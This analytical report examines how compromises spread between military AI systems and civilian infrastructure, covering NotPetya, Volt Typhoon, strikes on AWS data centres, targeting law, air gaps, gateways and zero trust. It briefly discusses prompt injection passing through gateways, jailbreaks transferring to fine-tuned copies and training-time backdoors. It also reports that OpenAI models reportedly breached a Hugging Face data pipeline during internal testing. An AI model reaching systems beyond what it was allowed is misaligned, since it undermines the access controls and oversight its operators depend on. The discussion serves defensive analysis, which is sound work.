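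AISI used a model to test its own cloud platform, and the model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' programs and data by combining five steps. The search cost less than £150, and AISI says a routine review would probably have missed the path. This was a controlled exercise on a working system, and it tested the kind of separation between users that armed forces rely on when they share a cloud.

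It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considered how AI might affect each. Lohn expects 44 separate effects and concludes that there is no single answer. Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, and the paper came out before the 2026 tests.

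An intruder has to get through every defence of a single target, but needs only one success across many targets. If an attack had a 15% chance of working on any one supplier, an intruder who tried 20 suppliers would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts were independent. Attacks that take less effort therefore favour an intruder who will accept any way in.

Defenders also benefit from the time attacks take, although AISI's results suggest that this advantage is shrinking. Defenders can observe their own networks too, but the ranges did not test that advantage properly because they had no human defenders.

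The need for reliability limits how freely defenders can use AI. An attacker can usually tolerate an agent that crashes a few machines, but a defender may not be able to. Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, expects AI-enabled attacks to grow partly because defenders cannot yet use the technology as freely as attackers. Defenders can also cause outages by patching in a hurry.

The US Army is nevertheless preparing to use AI agents for defence. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the Army's cyber command has "mapped out" an entire protection team made of them. Stanton supports automation but has said that nobody may release an agent on the Pentagon's network without understanding what it does. If an agent changed a setting during a battle, Stanton said, it could cut off an infantry soldier's radio. An agent with permission to change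 settings across a network would also be a valuable target, because an intruder who took it over would gain that permission.

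## Harm to civilian systems

Links between military and civilian systems can also harm civilians. Destructive malware that a state releases against one enemy may also hit companies on other continents. Intruders may hack into a water company because a military base depends on it. A commercial data centre may lose its legal protection from bombing if an armed force uses it.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. Researchers named it NotPetya because it looked like the ransomware Petya but worked differently. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for the attack and called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, but Russia denies involvement.

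The attackers started with M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. They broke into the company that made it and hid a backdoor in at least three updates between April and June 2017. The security company ESET found that the backdoor collected each customer's official registration number. The attackers could therefore have targeted particular organisations, as the SolarWinds intruders later did. Instead, they seem to have used the backdoor to infect M.E.Doc's customers indiscriminately.

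NotPetya spread by itself inside a victim's network. It used EternalBlue, an *exploit* (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for Windows file sharing. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly developed EternalBlue and kept the flaw secret for years. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it by June. NotPetya also copied passwords from the memory of each infected computer and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could infect many patched ones.

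The program then encrypted the computer's files and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The ransom demand was a disguise, because the attackers had no working way to restore the files, even for victims who paid.

NotPetya spread within networks it had already entered, rather than scanning the whole internet for new targets. It got out of Ukraine largely through foreign companies whose offices there were connected to the rest of the business. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that it entered the Danish shipping company Maersk through a single computer in Odesa that had M.E.Doc installed. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It recovered a vital directory of its users and computers only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one copy before NotPetya could reach it.

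Greenberg also collected the companies' losses:

| Company | Business | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $870 million |
| FedEx (through its subsidiary TNT Express) | Deliveries | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $188 million |

The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. According to the US Justice Department, Heritage Valley, a group of hospitals in Pennsylvania, could not use its computer systems for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week.

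The leaked exploit clearly made the attack worse, but it is hard to say by how much, because NotPetya could have spread through stolen passwords alone and companies had had three months to install the patch. A month before NotPetya, after the WannaCry ransomware spread with the same exploit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for stockpiling software flaws and compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

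NotPetya did not involve AI, but an armed force that discovered how to make a widely used foundation model misbehave would face a similar choice between telling the developer and keeping the method secret for use against an enemy. If the method leaked, attackers could use it against civilian users of the same model. Automation could also help a compromise spread. Small Wars Journal's *The AI Battlespace* (2026) describes a scenario in which a compromised AI system recommends a faulty configuration and automated tools install it across many networks.

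### Utilities that serve military bases

Military bases often buy electricity, water and telephone services from the same companies as the towns around them. An enemy who wanted to delay a deployment might therefore find it easier to attack the companies than the base.

US officials think a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon has prepared to do this. Microsoft and government agencies from five countries first described the group in May 2023. Its victims included organisations in Guam, a US territory in the Pacific with major air and naval bases. Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

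In February 2024, the NSA, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and their partners published a more detailed advisory. They had confirmed intrusions into multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The intruders had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. Some of the victims were small organisations with limited security that provided essential services to larger ones or to important locations.

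According to the advisory, the group typically enters through a flaw in a device at the edge of the network, such as a firewall or VPN appliance. It obtains an administrator's password, uses it to reach the server that checks logins, and copies the password database. It then moves towards the systems that control physical equipment. The group is hard to detect because it mostly uses genuine accounts and tools already on the computers.

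In one network, the intruders looked through connection settings saved on a server. These settings could have given them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The advisory does not report that they shut anything down.

The evidence for the intrusions is stronger than the evidence for their purpose. The agencies inferred with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt equipment, because its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. The inference is reasonable, since a water company holds few secrets that would justify years of effort. China denies responsibility, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Americans at a private meeting took ambiguous remarks by Chinese officials as an admission and as a warning over Taiwan.

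An attack on a power or water utility could affect military AI indirectly, because data centres need electricity and often water for cooling. A long outage could shut down the models running in a data centre once its backup supplies ran out. Households and hospitals on the same supply might lose power or water much sooner.

### The National Guard intrusion

Intruders in a military network can also gain information about civilian ones. The Army National Guard's part-time soldiers serve both their state and the federal government, so its units work closely with state agencies.

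Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, "extensively compromised" one state's Army National Guard network between March and December 2024, according to a June 2025 Department of Homeland Security memo that NBC News reported in July. The memo does not name the state. The intruders collected data that the network exchanged with its counterparts in every other state and at least four US territories. They also took administrator credentials and network diagrams, which could help them enter other networks.

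Civilian agencies are in danger because the Guard has a role in their security. In about 14 states, Guard units are integrated with *fusion centres*, where officials from different levels of government share information about threats. In at least one state, the Guard helps to defend the state's networks directly. An intruder who read the Guard's files might learn which civilian systems were weak and how their defenders planned to respond.

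The National Guard Bureau confirmed the compromise but said it had not prevented the Guard from carrying out its missions. Nobody has publicly documented the use of the stolen Guard data to break into a civilian agency, but the possibility is worth taking seriously. According to the memo, Salt Typhoon had stolen configuration files from other government bodies earlier in 2024, and at least one of these files later helped it compromise a device at another agency.

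### Attacks on Amazon's data centres

An enemy can also attack civilian systems that it considers part of the war effort. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS confirmed all three incidents and reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*.

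AWS divides each of its cloud regions into *availability zones*, separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that a region can survive the loss of one. Iranian drone strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists disruption at three large banks, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, an app for rides and deliveries. The zones protected customers against local breakdowns, but one attacker could hit several zones on the same day.

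The damage grew over the following months. AWS reported more disruption in Bahrain on 24 March after further drone attacks, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In April a second zone there failed, taking the whole Bahrain region offline. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that AWS said in September it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

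On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed a much larger strike, saying they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, wrote that CNBC could not verify the claim. Satellite images later supported the claim of a strike, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*, but this does not prove that the missiles destroyed the hub.

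Iran's explanations have varied. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that, after the March attacks, the Iranian news agency Fars said the aim in Bahrain was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Tom's Hardware reports more firmly that the Revolutionary Guards chose the site because it hosted US military work. For the July strike, The New York Sun reports that Iran cited Amazon's support for the US military's use of AI. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), describes the July strike as retaliation for American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant, though Iran could have had both motives.

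No public evidence establishes that the sites hit in March served military operations, according to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026). AWS did not answer DefenseScoop's question about US military work there. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps the US government's classified and more sensitive data in the United States, although some contractors' data might have been in the Gulf. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that AWS hosts Maven, but this does not mean Maven ran in the damaged buildings.

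US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). Iranian news agencies then published a list of dozens of facilities in the region, including major American companies' data centres, and called them "enemy technology infrastructure".

Cloud computing can bring such attacks to countries that are not at war. UNIDIR points out that an armed force may store its data in a neutral state, so an enemy trying to cut off its computing might strike far from the fighting. According to the legal analysis in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iran's wider bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain, which included strikes on the data centres, started an armed conflict between Iran and both countries.

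### When a data centre is a lawful target

The rules on targeting belong to international humanitarian law, which limits how parties may fight regardless of who started the war. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on civilian objects. It defines these as everything that is not a *military objective*. An object becomes a military objective only if it meets both parts of a test:

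1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but Just Security explains that the same test applies to them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. The law has no separate category for *dual-use objects*, which are facilities or systems that serve both civilian and military purposes. A dual-use data centre is therefore a military objective if it passes the test and a civilian object otherwise.

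"Use" means what the building does now, and "purpose" means its intended future use. Just Security's reasoning applies to data centres as follows.

| Data centre | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| Runs an AI system for an enemy's current operations | Usually yes |
| Stores enemy intelligence that is also backed up elsewhere | Usually yes, but destroying it brings less advantage |
| Trained a military model before the war and has no further military role | Not for that reason |
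| Belongs to a company with a military contract but does no military work | No |
| Holds only personnel records for civilian park rangers | No |

The attacker has to apply this test before striking. Bombing a building to find out whether it has a military role, as the Fars statement suggests Iran did, is therefore unlawful. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Commanders are rarely completely certain, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt makes an attack unlawful.

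Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the March strikes likely war crimes. Just Security says that they were unlawful if the sites had no current or planned military use, but that outsiders know too little to judge definitively. Just Security's position seems more defensible, although Iran's stated reason for the Bahrain strike counts against it.

### Counting the civilian harm

Under the rule of *proportionality*, a strike on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm.

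Suppose a building holds 1,000 servers and an armed force uses 50 of them. The United States and Israel would consider the whole building a military objective if a strike could not hit those 50 without damaging the rest, so the other 950 would not count as civilian losses. Under the other main view, held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the attacker must weigh the damage to any servers it can identify as purely civilian, and avoid that damage where feasible.

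Both views require the attacker to consider people outside the building. If a hospital lost a system it needed, the attacker would have to count any likely patient deaths it could foresee. Inconvenience alone doesn't count, so a few days without a banking app would probably have no legal weight unless they led to something like severe hunger. These effects are hard to foresee because outsiders seldom know which services run in a particular data centre.

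If an armed force can switch to a backup of its data in another country, destroying one building gains the attacker less, and if a bank can do the same, the strike harms fewer civilians. The March strikes could therefore have done most harm to customers too small or unprepared to keep a second copy, and little to a well-organised military user.

In the ICRC's view, an attacker may also have to use a cyber operation instead of a bomb if doing so would disable the military servers with less damage. That could spare the building, but it would give the attacker access to the cloud's control plane, where a mistake might affect customers in many countries.

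### Data and models under the law

Lawyers have not settled whether data is an "object". If it is, an attacker may not deliberately destroy civilian data and must count its loss in the proportionality assessment. Those who say it is not argue that an object has to be physical. The ICRC's answer, as its lawyer Jonathan Horowitz describes it in Lostri, Horowitz and Patja (2024), *IHL and Private Tech in Conflict, with Jonathan Horowitz*, is that a bank's paper records are a protected civilian object, and it would be strange if scanning them removed that protection. The question has practical importance after the permanent losses in Bahrain.

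States also disagree about what counts as an "attack". They generally agree that an operation counts if it is expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. The ICRC and some states would also include a cyber operation that only stops a system from working. Other states would not, and many have taken no position. The dispute matters because the rules on proportionality and precautions apply to attacks.

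Both disputes affect AI models, which are stored as files. If an enemy deleted a foundation model shared by a targeting team and several civilian companies, without damaging any equipment, the narrowest reading of the law would be that it had attacked no object, and the rules on attacks might not protect the companies. On the ICRC's reading, the enemy would have to consider the harm to the companies. Medical services have their own protection, which does not depend on whether data is an object.

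The distinction between past and current use is also hard to apply to AI. A data centre is not a target just because it finished training a military model last year, but it may be one if it will update the model next month. An outsider would struggle to tell which is the case, especially if the developer used the same building to train civilian models.

### Whether to separate military customers

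Article 58 of the protocol requires the side that might be attacked, to the maximum extent feasible, to try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. Even if that side fails, the attacker must still obey the rules on distinction and proportionality.

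The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) recommends that states physically or technically separate military infrastructure and services from civilian ones where feasible. The Record reports that the ICRC has given technology companies similar advice.

Just Security describes three ways to separate military systems from civilian ones. An armed force can avoid data centres that serve civilians, as South Korea did when it built its own. When North Korea attacked that centre in 2017, civilian services were unaffected, although separation did not protect the military's own data. An armed force can also buy commercial equipment but house it separately, as with the portable data centres that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If neither is practical, it can at least avoid sharing a building with hospitals and banks.

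Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, doubt that many companies can currently separate their customers. When a government buys an ordinary commercial product, the provider may be able to distinguish the government's work from other customers' only at the level of the individual user. The software that keeps a cloud's customers apart cannot stop a bomb from destroying the machines they share. Physical separation also has a drawback for the armed force. Israel, for example, argues that large technology companies offer computing power and storage that it could not get from state-owned data centres alone.

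Another objection is that separate buildings would single out the military sites. An enemy who identified one could strike it with less concern about civilian losses, and might need fewer strikes to disable the force's computing. This is a real military disadvantage, but a poor reason to leave civilians in the same building, because the duty is meant to keep them away from likely targets. A better response is to spread military computing across several dedicated sites and defend them.

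Physical separation is most justified for computing that directly supports combat, such as a targeting model, because an enemy gains most by destroying it. Moving every office account to a separate building would cost far more for each civilian it protected. The provider would also have to convince the enemy that its remaining sites were civilian. Hickey and colleagues suggest that companies publicise this, but doing so may not persuade a government that has already put the company on a target list.

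## Limiting how far a compromise spreads

Defenders can remove a link between two systems, restrict it to certain data, check whatever passes, or prepare to manage without it. Good controls can reduce risk as much as removing links. In the earlier worked example, better controls on the military system's ten neighbours lowered its yearly risk from 10.5% to about 2%. Disconnecting five neighbours would lower it only to 5.9%, and the military would have to disconnect nine to reach 2%. But controls can fail or be misconfigured, whereas a removed link needs no upkeep.

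### Physical isolation

An *air-gapped* system has no connection to outside networks, so staff bring in data and updates on discs or USB drives. An outsider who steals a password cannot use it to log in remotely, and malware that gets in cannot easily send data out.

Isolation has nevertheless failed in some well-known cases. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control systems had no internet connection. The attackers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, first infected Iranian companies linked to the industry, and someone apparently carried the worm into the plant on a USB drive or laptop. It spread over the local network, changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts think it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The worm also spread beyond the plant,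 and by September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

Agent.btz, another worm, got into US military networks in 2008. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote two years later that it started with an infected flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East and spread to unclassified and classified systems. The Pentagon banned USB drives for more than a year, and the clean-up reportedly took about 14 months. Isolation did help in one respect, because the worm had no direct route from the classified network back to its controllers. Nobody has published evidence that it got secret files out.

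Stuxnet required several previously unknown software flaws and detailed knowledge of the plant it targeted, so isolating a network probably excludes most attackers. Agent.btz is more worrying because it was much simpler and needed only one careless user.

Intruders can also reach computer systems by physically entering a site. In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sent teams on nine missions to test the physical security of military sites. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the teams found weaknesses at multiple facilities that would have let an intruder get into the computer systems.

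Isolated systems also tend to get security patches late. A connected computer can install a patch within hours, but for an isolated one, staff have to download, scan and test the patch, then carry it in. Until they finish, anyone who gets inside can use a flaw that the patch has made public. The delay occasionally helps. An isolated computer would probably not have received the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 until other customers had discovered the problem.

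Some armed forces now buy isolated versions of commercial clouds. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency ordered one from Google for the alliance's training and analysis centre in Poland, and the company that runs the German armed forces' IT had ordered a similar one earlier that year. Neither is connected to Google's public cloud, so an intruder in the public cloud's control plane could not log in to them from there. But Google still supplies the software, so a flaw or backdoor in an update would reach them when the update was installed.

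### Separate models

A military can also separate its models from civilian ones. Khlaaf and colleagues propose this because so many unknown people can influence commercial models, but "separate" can mean several things.

The cheapest way to separate a military model from civilian systems is to run a private copy of a commercial model on a military server. This keeps the military's questions and answers away from the company, but the copy has every weakness of the original. Fine-tuning the copy on military data changes it somewhat, but jailbreaks prepared on a public base model often still work on private versions. To remove most of the link, the military would need a model trained from scratch on data whose origin it knows. Such a model would cost far more and would probably be less capable, because much of a general-purpose model's ability comes from web text that the military would have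 to leave out.

For military AI, France separates its computers from civilian systems more than it separates its models. Its armed forces ministry has a supercomputer for military AI that is not connected to the internet, but the ministry has also signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a French company that sells models to civilian customers too.

The case for separating military AI from civilian systems is stronger for narrow tasks. A program that recognises vehicles doesn't need to be trained on text from across the web, and a ministry could realistically check where the program's training images came from. The ministry could use such a program in a weapon and keep a commercial assistant for paperwork.

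### Gateways between networks

Most military systems need some outside data, so the usual compromise is a cross-domain solution, a gateway that lets only approved data through.

The simplest one-way link is a *data diode*, often a fibre-optic cable with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. Software cannot make data flow backwards because the link has no hardware for sending it that way. The sender also gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send everything with spare copies or error correction.

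A diode that only lets data into a secret network protects the secrets, but a malicious file can still enter and do damage. If the diode only lets data out, nobody can attack through it, but secrets could leak. A power station that only has to report its output can use an outward diode. An intelligence system has to take data in, so it needs to inspect what arrives.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that a gateway first convert each file into a much simpler format, then send it through a one-way device to a second program, which checks that the result has the expected structure. Converting a document into plain pictures of its pages, for example, destroys any program hidden inside it.

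Converting data at the gateway works well against malicious code but poorly against false statements. A ship's false position is still a valid pair of coordinates, so conversion doesn't remove it. A prompt injection is ordinary text, so it gets through a conversion that removes everything except text. The gateway can accept only fixed fields such as position, speed and time. This would stop the prompt injection but also block the reports and messages that language models are useful for.

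Gateways can also separate one military network from another. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton described such a plan in November 2026. He heads both the Pentagon's cyber defence command and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) quotes him as refusing to let "a corps commander's dirty data" into SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. A corps commander could accept risks inside their own area, perhaps by sharing data that nobody has fully checked, but anything leaving the area for the wider network would have to pass through a security device.

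If an intruder in the Army's NGC2 command network relabeled a friendly vehicle, the false label might spread through the corps, but under the plan it would be checked before reaching anyone else. The check might not catch it, since the label would be in the right format.

Gateways make sharing data slower and less flexible. Each new type of data needs its own rules, and officials have to approve the gateway before anyone uses it. DOT&E reports that its cyber tests helped the Joint Fires Network, a targeting network for US forces in the Pacific, get this approval. If a gateway is too slow or rejects too much, staff will be tempted to carry files across on a USB drive, which is how malware got into US military networks in 2008.

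### How zero trust works

A traditional network checks people at its boundary and mostly trusts them once they are inside. A zero-trust network is designed on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside, so each request for a file or program goes through a *policy enforcement point*, software that allows or blocks it according to who is asking, from which device and for what. *Microsegmentation* divides the network into many small zones with checks between them.

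In the Army's NGC2 prototype, one stolen login was enough to reach everything. Zero trust would have limited an intruder to what the login's owner was allowed to see. Logs of each request would also help investigators afterwards.

The checks cannot detect malicious intent, so an intruder who steals the account of someone entitled to change target lists can still change them. Zero trust also depends on the system that verifies users' identities. When Storm-0558 forged login tokens with Microsoft's own key, the email service checked the signatures and accepted them. The Pentagon is still building its identity system. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that DISA was looking in November for a company to build a prototype identity system, which it called "the critical first layer" of its zero trust design.

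On a battlefield, a unit whose communications are jammed cannot use a distant server to check whether to trust a request. It can keep a local copy of the access rules, but a stolen account that headquarters has cancelled may then keep working until the unit reconnects.

The system also takes skill to run. Stanton said that giving it to a combatant command without training, and expecting good results in a fast-moving fight, "is a dream". A badly set rule could block a legitimate user at a critical moment.

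Stanton was more optimistic about AI intruders. During internal testing, OpenAI models had reportedly breached a data pipeline at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stanton told Harper that the same defences apply whether or not such an intrusion is intentional. That seems right for access controls, which allow or block a request regardless of the intent behind it.

### The 2027 deadline

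The Pentagon has set itself a deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year, to complete the 91 activities required for its "target level" of zero trust. In February 2025, its 58 components (the services, commands and agencies) had completed 14% of these activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the Pentagon's zero trust office, said the department was doing well but was not "anywhere close to being done".

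That figure is almost two years old, and activities can differ greatly in difficulty, so it is a poor guide to whether the Pentagon will finish on time. Other evidence is mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 24 of the Pentagon's business IT programmes and found that four had no plan for meeting the deadline and two had no cybersecurity strategy (GAO, *IT Systems Annual Assessment*, 2025). The Air Force has complained of slow decisions and undefined criteria for completing an activity (Department of the Air Force, *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*). If components can interpret "complete" differently, even a high completion percentage may not be a reliable measure of progress.

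Civilian agencies, like the military, have been slow to adopt zero trust. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies and found that 17 had not fully followed federal guidance. Officials cited limited staff and money among the reasons.

Even complete success in 2027 would leave out much of the equipment that military AI depends on. The schedule comes from Resnick (2025), in *Zero Trust Sprint Update*, a presentation by the head of the Pentagon's zero trust office:

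| End of fiscal year | Systems covered | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | IT on unclassified and secret networks | Target |
| 2030 (notional) | Operational technology | Target |
| 2032 | IT on unclassified and secret networks | Advanced |
| 2033 (notional) | Operational technology | Advanced |

*Operational technology* is equipment that controls physical processes, such as a base's power and water supply. The schedule sets no date for weapons, and in December 2025 the office had not yet issued its guidance for them. A command post could therefore meet the 2027 target while sending orders to drones that do not meet it.

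Some evidence suggests that zero trust works. Tests in fiscal 2022 suggested that even a partial version could help commands keep operating during an attack, if they had well-trained defenders (DOT&E). In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's *red teams*, which imitate enemy hackers, found it harder to get into military networks and stay there. DOT&E does not attribute this specifically to zero trust. It also says the red teams need more resources, so a well-funded enemy might have had less trouble.

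Military experts drew a more cautious lesson from the Cloud One breach, according to *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026). They see zero trust as a goal that keeps changing rather than an end state. An organisation can pass every check in 2027 and become vulnerable a month later by adding a badly configured application.

### Checking software and models

A digital signature shows that a file came from whoever holds the signing key and that nobody has changed it since. This stops an intruder from altering an update on its way to the customer. It doesn't help if the intruder gets in before the signing, as happened at SolarWinds and LiteLLM, or steals the key. Parts of Stuxnet carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

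Signatures can protect models too. If a server checks a model's signature each time it loads the model, an intruder who replaced the files on a cloud platform would also need the signing key to pass the check. The check would not reveal a backdoor that the model learned in training, because the developer would have signed the model with the backdoor already in it.

A *software bill of materials* is a list of the components in a program, including those that other people wrote. It is mainly useful after someone discovers a flaw in a component. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs, and organisations had to work out where they had it. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that one US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. With accurate lists, organisations could have done much of the search by querying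 a database.

Lists are much less informative for AI. A developer can name the base model and the datasets, but "text from the public web" doesn't identify the 250 documents that might matter. An armed force can still use a list to find which of its systems share a base model, and so which others to check if one behaves unexpectedly. Keeping the list up to date and acting on it takes staff that many suppliers do not have.

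### Managing without the link

Defenders can also reduce the harm from losing a link. GenAI.mil offers models from three companies, so its users could switch if one stopped working or a contract dispute removed it. Switching would help less against an attack that works on several models, and more suppliers can give attackers more ways in. After the Cloud One breach, Taylar Rajic told DefenseScoop that risks "cascade" when the Air Force depends on several vendors. A second supplier is most useful when it can take over the same job without sharing a login system or management tools with the first.

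People who can do the work by hand are another backup. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. A headquarters can likewise practise planning with paper maps and radio. The main drawback is that this takes time away from practice with the system staff will normally use. Manual work will also be slower, and no amount of practice would let staff propose targets as fast as Maven does. Staff could therefore realistically plan a supply convoy by hand, but manual control would be a poor substitute when intercepting a swarm of drones.

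Fast recovery can shorten the disruption. Restoring an AI model can be fairly simple if staff keep a signed copy offline to reload. Restoring a whole network is harder because staff have to find a backup from before the intrusion. If the Cloud One intruders were inside for six months, recent backups of the affected systems may contain whatever they left behind. Andrew Lohn told DefenseScoop that the focus should be on resilience and recovery speed, but also that "you can't really recover if you don't even know that you've been attacked".

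### The NSA's patching outage

Patching is one of the most effective ways to make a link safer, but it can break the systems it is meant to protect. On 17 November 2026, NSANet, which National Security Agency staff use to exchange classified information, began to fail intermittently. By the evening, the agency had closed its headquarters to most employees.

The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outage to patching related to PHP, a common programming language. He said the patching had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected" (Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The disruption lasted three days. Even after the network was running again, managers staggered staff arrivals because logging in put the greatest load on it (Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions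 in classified internal network*). The AWS outage of 2025 also had a second stage, when too many servers tried to reconnect at once.

The NSA said its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational, and Clayton said there had been no cyber-attack. But the outage shows that a classified network separated from the public internet can still fail because it uses the same software as other networks.

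It is less clear that haste was to blame. The agency called the work "scheduled routine maintenance", and Matishak reported that nobody had said whether AI or a person had found the flaw. But Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said AI was finding flaws so quickly that organisations were under pressure to patch them "immediately, often all at once" (ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026)).

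A calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off between patching at once and testing first. Suppose an untested patch has a 3% chance of causing an outage, and five days of testing would reduce this to 0.5%. If attackers have a 0.5% chance of exploiting the flaw on each day of delay, waiting raises the risk of an intrusion by about 2.5 percentage points, which is as much as testing lowers the risk of an outage. If AI raises the attackers' daily chance to 2%, waiting adds almost 10 percentage points. Patching at once then looks better unless an outage would be more than about four times as harmful as an intrusion, which is possible for a system in use during a battle.

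Staff can avoid part of this dilemma by patching a few machines first and keeping the old version ready to restore. Stanton thinks the Pentagon must also automate such changes to keep up with attackers, but told the same November audience that it cannot do so safely until it makes its networks simpler and more alike. Standardisation would make the effects of changes easier to predict, but more systems would share the same flaws.

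### What the testers found

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would face, including cyber-attack. Six could, four could not, and two partly could, with the shortfalls mainly due to cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30%, had passed. The improvement is encouraging, but it may reflect chance or the fact that DOT&E tests different systems each year. If the true pass rate were still 30%, at least six of 12 systems would pass in about one year in eight.

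In over 70 cyber assessments and related events, DOT&E found that connections between systems magnified the risk from local weaknesses. It also found that relying on the cloud had concentrated the risks of several missions on shared infrastructure. These findings are close to the two main concerns about connected systems, and they come from tests on working military networks rather than from models. The public version of the report gives no numbers for either effect, so their size is unclear.

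In one group of tests, red teams used access gained through commands around the world to prepare for and target activity in other regions. An enemy who wanted to disrupt operations in the Pacific might therefore start by compromising a headquarters in a quieter region.

DOT&E often found gaps in how commands shared intelligence about intrusions and reported them, but Navy ships reported more incidents when they had a specialist defence team on board and a prepared plan. The annual report also recommends testing the security of relevant suppliers and of the military's *software factories*, where its programs are built. An intruder in either could insert malicious code into software before it reaches users, as the SolarWinds hackers did.

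Testing has become weaker. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the GAO found staff cuts had allowed weapons to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", including in survivability. If fewer flaws are recorded, part of the reason may be that fewer people are looking for them.

### US rules for military AI

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of military AI. United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists threats the policy must cover, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering, copying of models and attacks through suppliers. It also names model serialisation attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model.

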